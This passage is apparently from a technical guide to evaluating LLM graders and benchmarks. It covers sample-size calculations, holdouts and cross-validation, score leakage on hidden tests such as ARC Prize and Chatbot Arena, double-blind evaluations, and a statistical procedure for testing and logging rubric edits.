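Let d be the share of verdicts that change and δ the true gain in agreement. Each answer adds +1 to the comparison if only the new judge is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 otherwise, so the variance is d − δ². The required number of cases, from a formula in Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, is

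n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the gain is real. If 10% of verdicts change, a 3-point gain requires

n = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 ≈ 860.

The same formula gives the smallest gain that a set of a given size can detect:

| Confirmation answers | Smallest detectable gain |
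|---|---|
| 200 | 6.1 points |
| 300 | 5.0 points |
| 400 | 4.4 points |
| 600 | 3.6 points |
| 860 | 3.0 points |
| 1,200 | 2.5 points |

With 400 answers, about 40 verdicts change, and the new judge must be right on at least 27 of them, an observed gain of 3.5 points, for the result to be significant. If the true gain is 3 points, the team should expect the new judge to be right on only 26, so it would miss the improvement slightly more than half the time.

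Detecting a 3-point gain takes about 430 answers if 5% of verdicts change and about 1,740 if 20% do. The team can estimate the share of changed verdicts on the development set.

The team needs many fewer answers if both judges grade the same ones. If the old judge agreed with the physicians on 80% of answers and each judge graded a separate sample, the team would need about 2,600 answers per judge to detect a 3-point gain. But calculators designed for separate samples can give the wrong sample size when a team adapts them to shared ones. Kotawala compared two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their results. The comparison needed 1,028 cases, but a common shortcut applied to three widely used formulas and tools gave 515.

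All of these figures treat the answers as independent, although there are four for each question. To correct for this, Kotawala multiplies the required number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per group and r is the correlation within a group. With four answers per question and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6. The 400 answers are therefore equivalent to 250 independent ones, and the smallest detectable gain rises to about 5.5 points.

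The correction can be much larger. Kotawala calculated that 432 questions would be enough to tell apart two neighbouring models on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard if the questions were independent. Because the gap between the models was concentrated in certain subjects, the corrected requirement was 13,621, more than the 12,032 questions in the test. That estimate is rough because it is based on only 14 subjects.

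### If the set is too small

The health team has three options if a 3-point gain would matter to it.

The team can collect more labels, which may take less work than it seems. The physicians don't have to grade every answer, because those that both judges grade the same way don't help show which judge is better. The team could collect one answer to each of 860 new questions and have both judges grade them. The physicians would then grade the roughly 86 answers on which the judges differ, mixed with some others so that they can't tell which are disputed. This would measure the gain, but the team would need a separate random sample to measure how often either judge agrees with the physicians overall.

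The second option is to make a coarser claim. The team can keep its 400 answers, say beforehand that it can reliably detect only gains of 4.4 points or more, and report the result with its uncertainty of about 3 points in either direction. This is often enough if the new judge is cheaper or faster and only has to be about as good as the old one. A non-significant result would not prove that the two judges are equal.

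Moving cases between sets is the least attractive option. A confirmation set of 860 would leave 340 answers for fitting and development. If the team used 200 of them for fitting and 140 for development, it could reliably detect only gains of about 7 points or more during development, so it would often put forward the wrong candidate. The team would also have to move the cases before anyone had read them.

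### Very small suites

Some evaluations have too few cases for any of these calculations to help. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that a paired test at the 5% level needs at least six changed verdicts to give a significant result. Five changes all in the same direction would have a 6.25% probability under chance, and six would have 3.1%. A holdout of five cases therefore can't produce a significant result, and with eight cases at least six would have to improve. With 60 tasks, six changes amount to 10 percentage points, and a true improvement on 5% of the tasks would reach significance only about 8% of the time.

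Wahi's ten evaluation suites had between 9 and 100 cases. In the largest, optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 fitting cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim about new cases, because the two gains were so similar. But the held-out gain was a net of two cases, and rerunning the suite unchanged could shift the result by one case, so the evidence is weak even if the improvement was real.

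The other holdouts contained four to eight cases, so each case was worth 12 to 25 points. Wahi uses those scores only to detect gross failures. For suites with fewer than 20 cases, the loop uses no holdout and relies on checks of the proposed text, such as whether it copies phrases from a fitting case.

Skipping the holdout is reasonable when it would contain only four cases, which would reveal almost nothing and are more useful for optimisation. But the resulting score then describes only the cases in the suite. To support a broader claim, the team can freeze the new version and test it on cases that arrive afterwards. If the team applies the same optimiser to several suites, it can also pool their holdouts. Eight suites with five held-out cases each give 40 cases for testing whether the optimiser helps in general, but not whether it helped on a particular suite.

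### Cross-validation

When cases are scarce, cross-validation allows each one to be used for both fitting and testing, in different rounds. The health team might pool its fitting and development sets, which together contain 800 answers to 200 questions, and divide them into five folds of 40 questions. An optimiser writes a judge prompt using four folds, and the team scores that prompt on the fifth. The team repeats this until it has tested on each fold once.

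The average score now uses 800 answers instead of 300, which lowers the smallest detectable gain from 5.0 to about 3.1 points. The 3.1 is approximate because the prompts come from overlapping data. The score also measures the optimiser rather than any one prompt, since each fold tested a different prompt.

If the team tries ten optimiser settings this way and reports the best score, selection inflates it again. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the setting separately for every test fold:

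1. Set one of the five folds aside.
2. Compare the ten settings by cross-validation on the other four.
3. Run the optimiser with the best setting on all four.
4. Score the result on the fold set aside, then repeat with the next fold.

The average of the five scores estimates how well the whole procedure, including the choice of setting, works on new questions. Computing this average takes 205 optimiser runs, 41 for each fold.

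Both methods require the procedure to start afresh for each fold, which a program can do but a person can't. If an engineer reads an answer in the third fold and notices that the judge overlooks children's doses, she may add a line about doses to the instructions from which every optimiser run starts. The third fold is then no longer unseen data for any run, even though the code keeps the folds separate. The same happens when someone rewrites a criterion or drops an approach after looking at the errors.

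The team should therefore use cross-validation only on the 800 answers and leave the other 400 alone. *CHiPS* (2026), a study on identifying who wrote Romanian texts, combined the methods in this way. It assigned whole texts to the sets before cutting them into fragments. It trained its final ranking model only on predictions from models that had not seen the text, and used a separate test set once at the end.

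### Balancing the sets and grading the answers

A random split can leave one set with very few questions from a small slice. If 15 of the 300 questions concern pregnancy, the confirmation set should get five, but there is about a 7% chance that it gets two or fewer. Stratification prevents this by dividing each important category separately in the same proportions. The team can stratify by slice and by the physicians' grade, so that no set has an unusual share of poor answers. It must still keep all answers to a question in the same set.

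Stratification does not make a small slice informative; five pregnancy questions, for example, give only 20 related answers. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, runs significance tests only on whole test categories, and its analysis program marks any slice with fewer than 25 pairs as "insufficient sample". When a power calculation showed that 30 pairs could reveal only very large differences in refusals, the protocol raised the number of pairs in that category to 50 before the test.

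The physicians who grade the confirmation answers should not see any candidate judge's verdicts. Suppose the old and new judges are equally good, and each is right on 20 of the 40 answers where they differ. A physician who sees the new judge's verdicts might accept 5 of the 20 that are wrong. The count would then be 25 to 15 in favour of the new judge, which would appear to gain 2.5 points.

Corrections to the grades can have the same effect. If the team asks physicians to reconsider only the answers on which the new judge lost, every grade they change will favour it. The physicians should settle disagreements among themselves before either judge runs. If the team later suspects errors, it should send the physicians every disputed answer, without saying which judge gave which verdict.

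The people who tune the judge should not see the confirmation grades either. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested automatic rewrites of rubric clauses on summaries and conversations that people had already graded. They split the data by article or conversation, and did not extract the human grades for the evaluation part until they had fixed the rubrics, the judges' settings and the sample. The program that rewrote the clauses never used human grades, so it could not have fitted the new wording to them.

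## Keeping test data out of the developer's reach

The health team protects its 400 confirmation answers by using them only once. The owner of a shared test can't do that, because many developers want scores from it and most come back with new versions. Suppose a hospital group wants to buy an assistant and has written its own 400 questions. It keeps them secret, runs each supplier's assistant on them and tells the supplier what percentage of the answers passed.

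### What a score gives away

The health team's assistant passes 280 of the hospital's questions, or 70%. The team adds an instruction about doses for children and submits again, and the assistant passes 286, or 71.5%. The hidden test therefore probably includes some questions about children's doses. By trying one topic after another, the team can work out what the hospital asks about and which style of answer its graders accept, without seeing a question.

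Suppliers would learn faster if they could see the questions and only the grades were secret, as in the Kaggle competitions. They could then change one answer at a time, and a rise from 70% to 70.25% would mean the new answer passes. If the questions are secret too, a supplier can change only the assistant, which usually affects many answers at once.

The hospital can slow the leak by limiting how many versions each supplier may submit. The standard error of one score is 2.3 points, so the best of 50 equally good versions would score about 5 points too high by luck, and the best of four about 2.4 points. With a limit of four, however, a supplier who submits a version with a bug loses a quarter of its allowance, and some suppliers may open extra accounts. The limit also does little to reduce the inflation of the top score in the ranking, because 100 suppliers with four entries each still produce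 400 scores, and the best of 400 equally good entries would be about 7 points too high.

Rounding scores to the nearest 2 points hides most small changes. It also hides real gains of a point or so, although a test with 400 questions can't establish gains that small. A determined supplier can get round it by finding a version just below a rounding boundary, where one more pass raises the published score by 2 points. Delaying the scores limits how often a supplier can react to them. If the hospital reports once a month, a supplier can react at most 12 times a year, but may have to wait weeks to learn whether an urgent fix worked.

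The hospital could also split its questions, as Kaggle does, giving feedback on 100 and ranking the suppliers on the other 300 at the end. Suppliers then can't overfit to the ranking questions, provided each chooses its final entry before seeing its score on them. Both scores are less precise than a score on all 400 questions, with standard errors of 4.6 points for the feedback score and 2.6 for the ranking score. The split also works for only one round, because publishing the ranking reveals the scores the hospital had withheld.

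Disclosing every attempt lets readers allow for the leak, though it doesn't stop it. A buyer who knows that a score of 76% is the best of 50 attempts can treat it with more suspicion than a supplier's only score. Suppliers dislike disclosure because it reveals failed and unreleased versions to competitors. The hospital should keep the log of attempts itself, since a supplier could leave some out.

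Replacing the questions stops suppliers from benefiting from what they have learned about individual items, but physicians have to write and check the new ones, and old and new scores are no longer directly comparable. As with the new ImageNet photographs, a lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. The hospital could check this by running both tests on an assistant that nobody had tuned against the old one. If that assistant also scores lower on the new questions, they are probably harder.

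### ARC Prize and its 100 private tasks

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles in which a program sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the competition, acknowledged after the 2024 round that the private test set had only 100 tasks and had not changed since 2019. Competitors had made on the order of 10,000 submissions in total, which ARC Prize said created some risk of overfitting.

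In the worst case, that risk is large. If a program solves half of such tasks, its score on a set of 100 has a standard error of 5 points. The best of 10,000 independent, equally good programs would then score about 19 points above their true rate of 50%. For comparison, the best private score rose by 22.5 points during 2024, from 33% to 55.5%.

The real inflation was probably much smaller. Many entries were weak or closely related, and competitors submitted programs without seeing the private tasks. Each answer is a whole grid, so random guesses almost never succeed and a vote among them would gain nothing. Still, nobody can calculate the inflation from the number of attempts alone, and the only good way to measure it is with a fresh set of tasks.

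ARC Prize also had to protect the private set from the companies whose models it tested. Commercial models run on their owners' servers, so testing one sends the tasks to its owner. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the leaderboard for these models used 100 separate "semi-private" tasks, and the fully private ones were kept for the competition. ARC Prize also planned a new benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, for 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, linked this plan to the old set's small size and heavy use.

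Under its later testing policy, ARC Prize gets providers to agree not to retain the test data, and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. Only a few trusted parties can access the private set. ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can tune on the public tasks, so their scores there should be higher, and a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

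The gap between public and private scores is hard to interpret. When ARC Prize set up its leaderboard, it found that the public tasks seemed easier than the private ones. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists small samples, contamination, overfitting and uneven difficulty as possible reasons. The gap also shrinks as models approach 100% on both sets. A model that improves from 60% to 95% on the public set and from 50% to 93% on the private set can narrow the gap from 10 points to 2 without any leak.

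### Selective publication on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which its operators now call Arena, has no fixed set of questions to hide. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, it should win a share of about

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their contests, ignoring ties. A lead of 50 points means winning 57% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means 64%.

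Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test many unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4, they counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Including the separate leaderboard for images, Meta's total was 43. The researchers identified each model's maker by asking the model who had trained it, so some of these attributions may be wrong. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

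LMArena's operators disputed that the practice was secret or preferential. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they cited a policy published in March 2024 and wrote that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and inferred that only some providers knew about the option.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a company could gain. The paper gives two incompatible figures from its simulations: about 50 points from testing 20 variants in the main text, and about 100 points from only 10 in a summary of the findings. The result depends on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. By the calculation used for the health team's twenty versions, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65. LMArena objected that the researchers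 had chosen the spread arbitrarily, so neither figure measures what happened on the real leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the site. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the 17-point difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, but a provider that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise. Because the intervals overlap, one pair of scores can't establish how large the benefit usually is.

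LMArena estimates that testing 50 variants raises the published score by about 11 points at 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. If the published model then collects another 3,000 votes from new visitors, the inflation halves, and it keeps shrinking as more votes arrive.

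Fresh votes remove only the advantage that comes from luck. If the variants really differ, the provider also finds the one that Arena's visitors like best. LMArena regards this as useful, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a company that tests 27 variants still has an advantage over one that tests a single variant, and the qualities that appeal to Arena's visitors may not make a model more useful elsewhere.

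A published score can also mislead when the model tested differs from the one released, as with Meta's Llama 4 entry on the Arena leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was a customised version, optimised for human preference. They added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

### The separate effect of extra data

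The most widely quoted figure from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a gain of 112%, comes from an experiment on access to Arena's data, not from choosing the best of many variants. Singh and colleagues trained a model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena contests, and compared each version with a model from Meta. The trained model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra data did not make the model better in general.

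The comparisons used ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena users, with a language model as the judge. LMArena is right that this does not measure a gain on the live leaderboard. But ArenaHard rankings correlate closely with Arena's, so the experiment is reasonable evidence that training on visitors' prompts would help on the live leaderboard too.

Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat some of them. Of the prompts that Cohere received through the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Private testing gives a company more prompts. In the researchers' trial, running three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%.

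### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant and limit each provider to a small number of variants, such as three at a time. Arena adopted neither rule. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in May 2025, a released model's score was provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and release all votes behind the leaderboard.

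By April 2026, the fresh-vote rule covered any model that a provider had tested anonymously and then released, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). The policy now specifies "enough" votes instead of a fixed number. A company that wants a score published shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the same one it will release. Arena removes the score if the two turn out to differ.

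The current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still let a provider test several private variants and withdraw unreleased ones, but nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. These rules deal well with luck and with swapped models. However, readers can't see how many variants a provider tried, so they can't judge how much it tuned its model to Arena's visitors.

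### Tests in which neither side sees the other's assets

Arena's promise of confidentiality rests on its policies. In the past, an outside evaluator of a commercial model also had to rely on promises, because either the evaluator sent its prompts to the company or the company gave the evaluator its model weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a trial at Google DeepMind that avoided both. It used an enclave, a sealed part of a server whose contents even the server's operator can't read. Such a test works roughly as follows:

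1. The company supplies its model weights in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with its prompts.
2. Both sides approve the program that will run the test.
3. The program starts inside the enclave, and the hardware issues a signed statement that identifies it.
4. Each side checks this statement and releases its decryption key only to the approved program.
5. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave.
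6. The evaluator gets the results, while the company sees neither the prompts nor the responses.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software that handled submission, approval and execution. Two organisations ran tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. An earlier trial in 2024, between Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

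An enclave prevents the company from reading or storing the prompts, but scores still leak information. If the company learns its score after each of 50 versions, it can still pick the luckiest one. The enclave also doesn't correct bad questions or wrong grades, and secrecy makes these errors harder for the company to challenge. Unless someone compares the tested weights with those in the public product, customers can't be sure they are getting the model that was tested.

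A neutral host is a simpler solution. NIST (2026) launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July. Data providers give NIST a non-public data set and a task, and model providers submit models for testing on it. NIST runs the tests in its own closed environment and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. Unlike in the double-blind pilot, one organisation holds both the data and the models, so both sides have to trust it. According to its *FAQs*, NIST protects both as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

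AITE started with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics data and events in video. Its first results came from a single model. NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks in four phases, at a pace that depends on capacity and interest. For now, NIST warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

### Public or private

All these arrangements make a test harder to exploit but also harder to check. Anyone can find a wrong answer in a public benchmark's key, rerun the evaluation or study where a model fails, but developers can also train on the benchmark. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older programming problems from one website and none of ten recent ones, which suggests it had memorised the older solutions.

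A private benchmark avoids much of this, but outsiders have to take its quality on trust. It may be called a test of general intelligence when most of its questions are about programming. Its owner may also have reasons to please the companies it ranks. Truong and colleagues warn of this conflict where one organisation both runs a benchmark and sells services to developers. Arena now does both, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. This doesn't show that Arena favours its customers, but it makes the published votes and rules more important.

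Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answer key and scoring rules secret, while publishing what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. Their model is the SAT, the American university entrance test. Its owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They argue that AI tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT because every question sent to a company's server can end up in the company's logs and later in its training data.

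Economic theory partly supports secrecy. Truong and colleagues describe a model in which an employer announces two possible ways of weighting performance measures and picks one at random. A risk-averse employee then has to work on all the measures instead of only the most rewarding one. The hospital could do the same with two sets of rubric weights. However, the result depends on the model's assumptions, and secrecy is less useful if developers respond to a known test by making real improvements.

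Keeping the scoring rules secret goes too far for most purposes. When the health team compared versions A and B, changing the pass mark alone reversed the result. Outsiders who don't know the pass mark can't tell whether the owner chose it to favour someone. The hospital can publish its pass mark and its method of averaging without revealing any questions.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Whom they must trust |
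|---|---|---|
| Public questions and answers | Every question, grade and error | Developers, not to train or tune on the questions |
| Private questions sent to the developer's server | The design, if published | The owner, to write and grade fairly; the developer, not to keep the questions |
| Neutral host | The design and the published scores | The host, to protect both sides' assets and grade correctly |
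| Double-blind test | The design and the published scores | The makers of the hardware and software; the evaluator, to write and grade fairly |
| Live voting | The votes and the ranking method, if published | The operator, to treat providers equally; visitors, to vote honestly |

Suppliers and physicians would not need to trust the hospital as much if it published its old questions, with the answers and grades, whenever it replaced them. They could then find mistakes, although only after the scores had influenced a purchase. The hospital would also have to keep writing new questions. By contrast, NIST often keeps the data from its long-running face recognition tests secret even after an evaluation ends.

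## Limiting and testing edits to a rubric

Secret questions do not protect a score if someone can rewrite the rubric that produces it. The health team owns its rubric and sometimes has good reasons to change it. But the people who propose a change usually know which answers it will affect, and often which version of the assistant it will help. The team should therefore limit the number of edits it tries and test each one on answers that nobody used in writing that edit.

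### Why rubrics need editing

Some criteria turn out to be ambiguous. "Names the symptoms that call for urgent care" makes sense for a question about chest pain, but a question about mild acne involves no such symptoms, and the judge may mark the criterion as unmet where a physician would mark it as met. Other problems come from answers that nobody foresaw. Suppose a new version of the assistant sometimes asks for a child's weight before it recommends a dose. Physicians approve, but the reply fails because it meets few of the 12 criteria.

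In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union published *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide accepts that evaluators may need to refine a rubric after seeing early outputs, and asks them to document every iteration, including what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

People who edit a rubric need a record of their edits because each edit is another chance to overfit. If they rewrite a criterion while looking at ten answers that the judge misgraded, the new wording will probably suit those ten, whether or not it improves the grading of other answers.

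An edit can also fit the rubric to a preferred result. Suppose version B of the assistant narrowly loses to version A, and someone who worked on B notices that the rubric fails replies that ask for a child's weight. The criterion is wrong, and correcting it puts B ahead. But nobody was looking for faults that lower A's score. If the rubric has several faults that lower A's score and several that lower B's, and the team corrects only those that affect B, it can make B win through edits that are each correct.

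### A procedure for one edit

The team can handle each edit as follows:

1. Save the current rubric under a version number, with the judge's model, prompt and settings.
2. Write down the error that the edit should fix.
3. Change one thing.
4. Have the judge grade the same answers with the old and the new rubric.
5. Count the verdicts that the edit corrects and those that it spoils, and keep the two counts separate.
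6. Repeat the count on answers that nobody used to write or choose the edit.
7. Log the edit and its results, even if the team rejects it.
8. After the last edit, freeze the rubric and regrade every system in the comparison.

The International Network suggests numbering versions with semantic versioning, a software convention that uses three numbers, such as 1.2.0. The first goes up for a significant change in design, the second for an addition or adjustment, and the third for a bug fix. Even a small correction to a rubric's wording can change verdicts, so the team should regrade after any change to the text.

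The health team's first edit is to the criterion "names the warning signs and explains why they matter", which the judge marks as met even when an answer only lists the signs. The team writes this error down before editing, so that it is clear which verdicts the edit has to correct and nobody can later justify the edit by some other improvement. The edit adds one sentence: "Mark as unmet if the answer gives no reason for any of the signs." If the team also shortened another criterion at the same time, it could not tell which change had caused a new error.

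To compare the edited rubric with the old one, the team should run the old one again instead of relying on stored verdicts, because the provider may have changed the judge model since. Running the old rubric twice also shows how many verdicts change without any edit. According to the International Network's guide, a model's outputs can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choices. If two runs of the old rubric differ on 3 answers out of 100, and the edit changes 8 verdicts, chance may explain several of the 8.

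### Counting corrections and new errors

Suppose physicians mark the warning-signs criterion on 100 answers, and the judge agrees with them on 80. With the new wording, the judge corrects 6 of its 20 wrong verdicts but spoils 2 of its 80 correct ones. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICWORLD*, use these same numbers to illustrate two rates:

correction rate = corrected / initially wrong = 6 / 20 = 30%

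degradation rate = spoiled / initially correct = 2 / 80 = 2.5%

Overall agreement rises from 80% to 84%. An edit that corrected 16 verdicts and spoiled 12 would also raise it to 84%, but its degradation rate would be 15%. If the team looked only at overall agreement, it would consider the two edits equally good. If it counted corrected and spoiled verdicts separately, it would see that the second edit fixes most of the errors but spoils many correct verdicts, and it could look for a narrower wording that keeps the corrections. It should also read the 12 spoiled verdicts, since they may all concern one kind of answer.

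### How RubricWorld tests an edit

Pu and colleagues built RubricWorld, a program that carries out most of this procedure automatically. They tested it on student essays with scores from 1 to 6 and on two sets of short answers. The program treats each score as a series of yes-or-no decisions at the boundaries between neighbouring scores. At the boundary between 3 and 4, for example, the judge decides whether an essay deserves more than a 3. One round goes like this:

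1. The program finds a group of similar errors, such as essays that deserved a 3 and received a 4.
2. A language model proposes five edits to the wording for that boundary.
3. A predictor trained on the effects of earlier edits estimates how many errors each proposal would correct and cause, and the program picks the most promising one.
4. The judge grades the training answers with and without that edit. The predictor learns from the result, even if the program later rejects the edit.
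5. The judge grades a fresh batch of answers with and without the edit, and this comparison decides whether the edit stays.

The researchers kept the data for these steps separate. For the essays, they used up to 400 graded answers to find errors and measure effects, 150 to tune the predictor, 1,500 for the acceptance tests and 2,596 for the final test. The method requires a new batch for every acceptance test because the outcome for one edit influences which edits the program proposes next. In a short-answer data set, automatic checks found some answers in more than one pool, so the researchers removed the duplicates.

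The program accepts an edit only if it meets two conditions on the fresh batch:

- The lower confidence bound on the correction rate at the target boundary is at least 0.80.
- The upper confidence bound on the degradation rate is at most 0.08 at every protected boundary.

The researchers choose the protected boundaries before they see any outcomes, so they can't drop a boundary where an edit did badly.

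The health team's edit would fail both conditions. A criterion that is either met or unmet has only one boundary, so the team needs two bounds and can allow each a 2.5% chance of error, for a total of 5%. The edit corrected 6 of 20 errors, so the lower bound on the correction rate is 12%. It also made 2 of 80 correct verdicts wrong. The observed degradation rate is therefore 2.5%, but its upper bound is 8.7%, which is slightly too high.

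When GPT-5 mini judged the essays, the confidence bounds more than halved the loss of agreement with human scores. Pu and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, 100 is perfect, and large errors count more than small ones.

| Rule for accepting an edit | Agreement on the final test | Degradation on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effects only | 41.2 | 14.2% |
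| Observed effects, without confidence bounds | 46.0 | 7.8% |
| Confidence bounds on a fresh batch | 45.1 | 3.2% |

The bounds cost 0.9 points of agreement, less than the typical variation between runs.

RubricWorld raised the share of essays given exactly the right score from 18.2% to 46.7%, while the best competing method reached 24.1%. RubricWorld's gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that gave every essay a 3 would have been right 37% of the time.

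It is also unclear how the accepted edits produced this gain. The edits that the program selected for testing corrected only 16.2% of their target errors on average, so at most about one in five can have corrected 80% or more. A run of five rounds would then have accepted at most about one edit, and that edit would have had to produce nearly all the improvement.

### How many graded answers an edit needs

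Even a perfect result on a small batch is not enough to pass. If an edit's true correction rate were only 80%, it would still correct all of n wrong verdicts with probability 0.8ⁿ. This probability falls below 2.5% at n = 17. Similarly, if its true degradation rate were 8%, it would leave all of n correct verdicts intact with probability 0.92ⁿ, which falls below 2.5% at n = 45. The team therefore needs at least 17 initially wrong and 45 initially correct verdicts, and more if anything goes wrong:

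| Exceptions in the batch | Initially wrong verdicts needed if this many stay wrong | Initially correct verdicts needed if this many get spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 45 |
| 1 | 26 | 68 |
| 2 | 34 | 88 |

Testing on a batch of the minimum size would reject most good edits. An edit that truly corrects 95% of errors and spoils 1% of correct verdicts has only a 27% chance of a perfect result on 17 errors and 45 correct verdicts. The chance rises to 71% with 34 errors and 88 correct verdicts, where the test allows up to two uncorrected errors and two spoiled verdicts.

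The wrong verdicts are harder to collect. If the judge misgrades the criterion on 20% of answers, physicians have to mark about 170 answers to find 34 errors. If it misgrades 10%, they have to mark about 340. The number of answers physicians can mark therefore limits how many edits the team can properly test. Before it starts, the team should set a maximum number of edits, perhaps three before the next comparison, and use them on the errors that matter most to patients.

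An edit to one criterion can change the verdicts on the other 11, because the judge's prompt contains all 12. To protect all 12 criteria, the team would divide the 5% over 13 bounds, one for the correction and 12 for possible damage. The team would then need at least 25 wrong verdicts on the target criterion, up from 17, and at least 67 correct verdicts on each of the 12 criteria, up from 45. The same answers can be used for all the criteria, so much of the extra work is marking.

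RubricWorld's thresholds won't suit every team, because an edit can meet both and still make an already accurate judge worse. Suppose the judge is wrong on 5 answers in 100. An edit that corrects 80% of the errors and spoils 8% of the correct verdicts would correct 4 verdicts and spoil about 8. Under these limits, an edit is certain to help only if the judge is wrong on more than one answer in 11.

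The requirement on corrections can also be too strict. If a new wording corrects 20 of 40 errors and does no damage, the lower bound is 34%. The wording would fail RubricWorld's requirement, although the health team would probably want to keep it. The team could instead require a lower bound of 30% and tighten the limit on damage, as long as it sets both thresholds before testing the edit.

### Logging edits, including rejected ones

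Suppose the team keeps RubricWorld's limits and has physicians mark 125 new answers for each edit. Its log might contain these entries:

| Error to fix | Corrected | Spoiled | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge credits bare lists of warning signs | 33 of 34 | 1 of 91 | Accept as version 1.1.0 |
| The judge fails replies that ask for a child's weight | 14 of 31 | 2 of 94 | Reject |
| The judge accepts "see a doctor soon" as urgent-care advice | 9 of 9 | 0 of 116 | Undecided, too few errors |

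The third edit made no mistakes, but with only nine errors to correct, the lower bound is 66%. Pu and colleagues call such an edit "unsupported" and keep the old rubric, as they do after a rejection. Distinguishing unsupported edits from rejected ones still helps the team, which could collect more answers to test the third edit but would have to reword the second.

The log should include rejected edits because readers need to know how many edits the team tried. Recording them also helps the team avoid retesting similar ideas months later.

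### Why one successful test does not cover the next edit

The effect of an edit depends on the rest of the rubric. Pu and colleagues illustrate this with an edit applied to two versions of an essay rubric with similar accuracy. On the first version, it corrected 41 answers and spoiled 10, raising accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6%. On the second, it corrected 7 and spoiled 23, lowering accuracy from 28.6% to 25.4%. One example can't show how common such reversals are, but because they can happen, the health team can't adopt two edits together just because each passed a separate test on version 1.0.0. It has to adopt one and test the other again on the new version.

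RubricWorld's 5% limit on errors likewise applies to a single edit, not to a series. To keep the limit at 5% across five edits, the health team would have to divide it among ten bounds, which would raise the minimum for each edit to 24 wrong and 64 correct verdicts. Longer series soon require too much data to test this way. Pu and colleagues also ran 100 rounds on the essays, but dividing 1,500 answers over 100 rounds leaves only 15 per batch, too few to accept even a perfect edit. They treat long runs without enough fresh data as observations with no statistical guarantee.

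In those runs, accuracy stayed near 41%, while the share of decisions that an earlier edit broke and no later edit fixed fell towards 2 points. Because later fixes can hide earlier damage in the overall accuracy, the team should keep a list of broken decisions and recheck them after each new edit.

### Freezing the rubric

Once the team has used up its edits, it freezes the rubric and grades all the assistants again. Suppose version A of an assistant passed 69% of the questions under rubric 1.0.0, and version B passes 72% under 1.1.0. The 3-point difference could come from changes to the assistant, the rubric or both. The International Network's guide therefore recommends using the same criteria, rubric and graders for all the outputs being compared. If the team has stored A's answers, it only has to run the judge again to regrade them. The team should always state the rubric version when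 it publishes a score.

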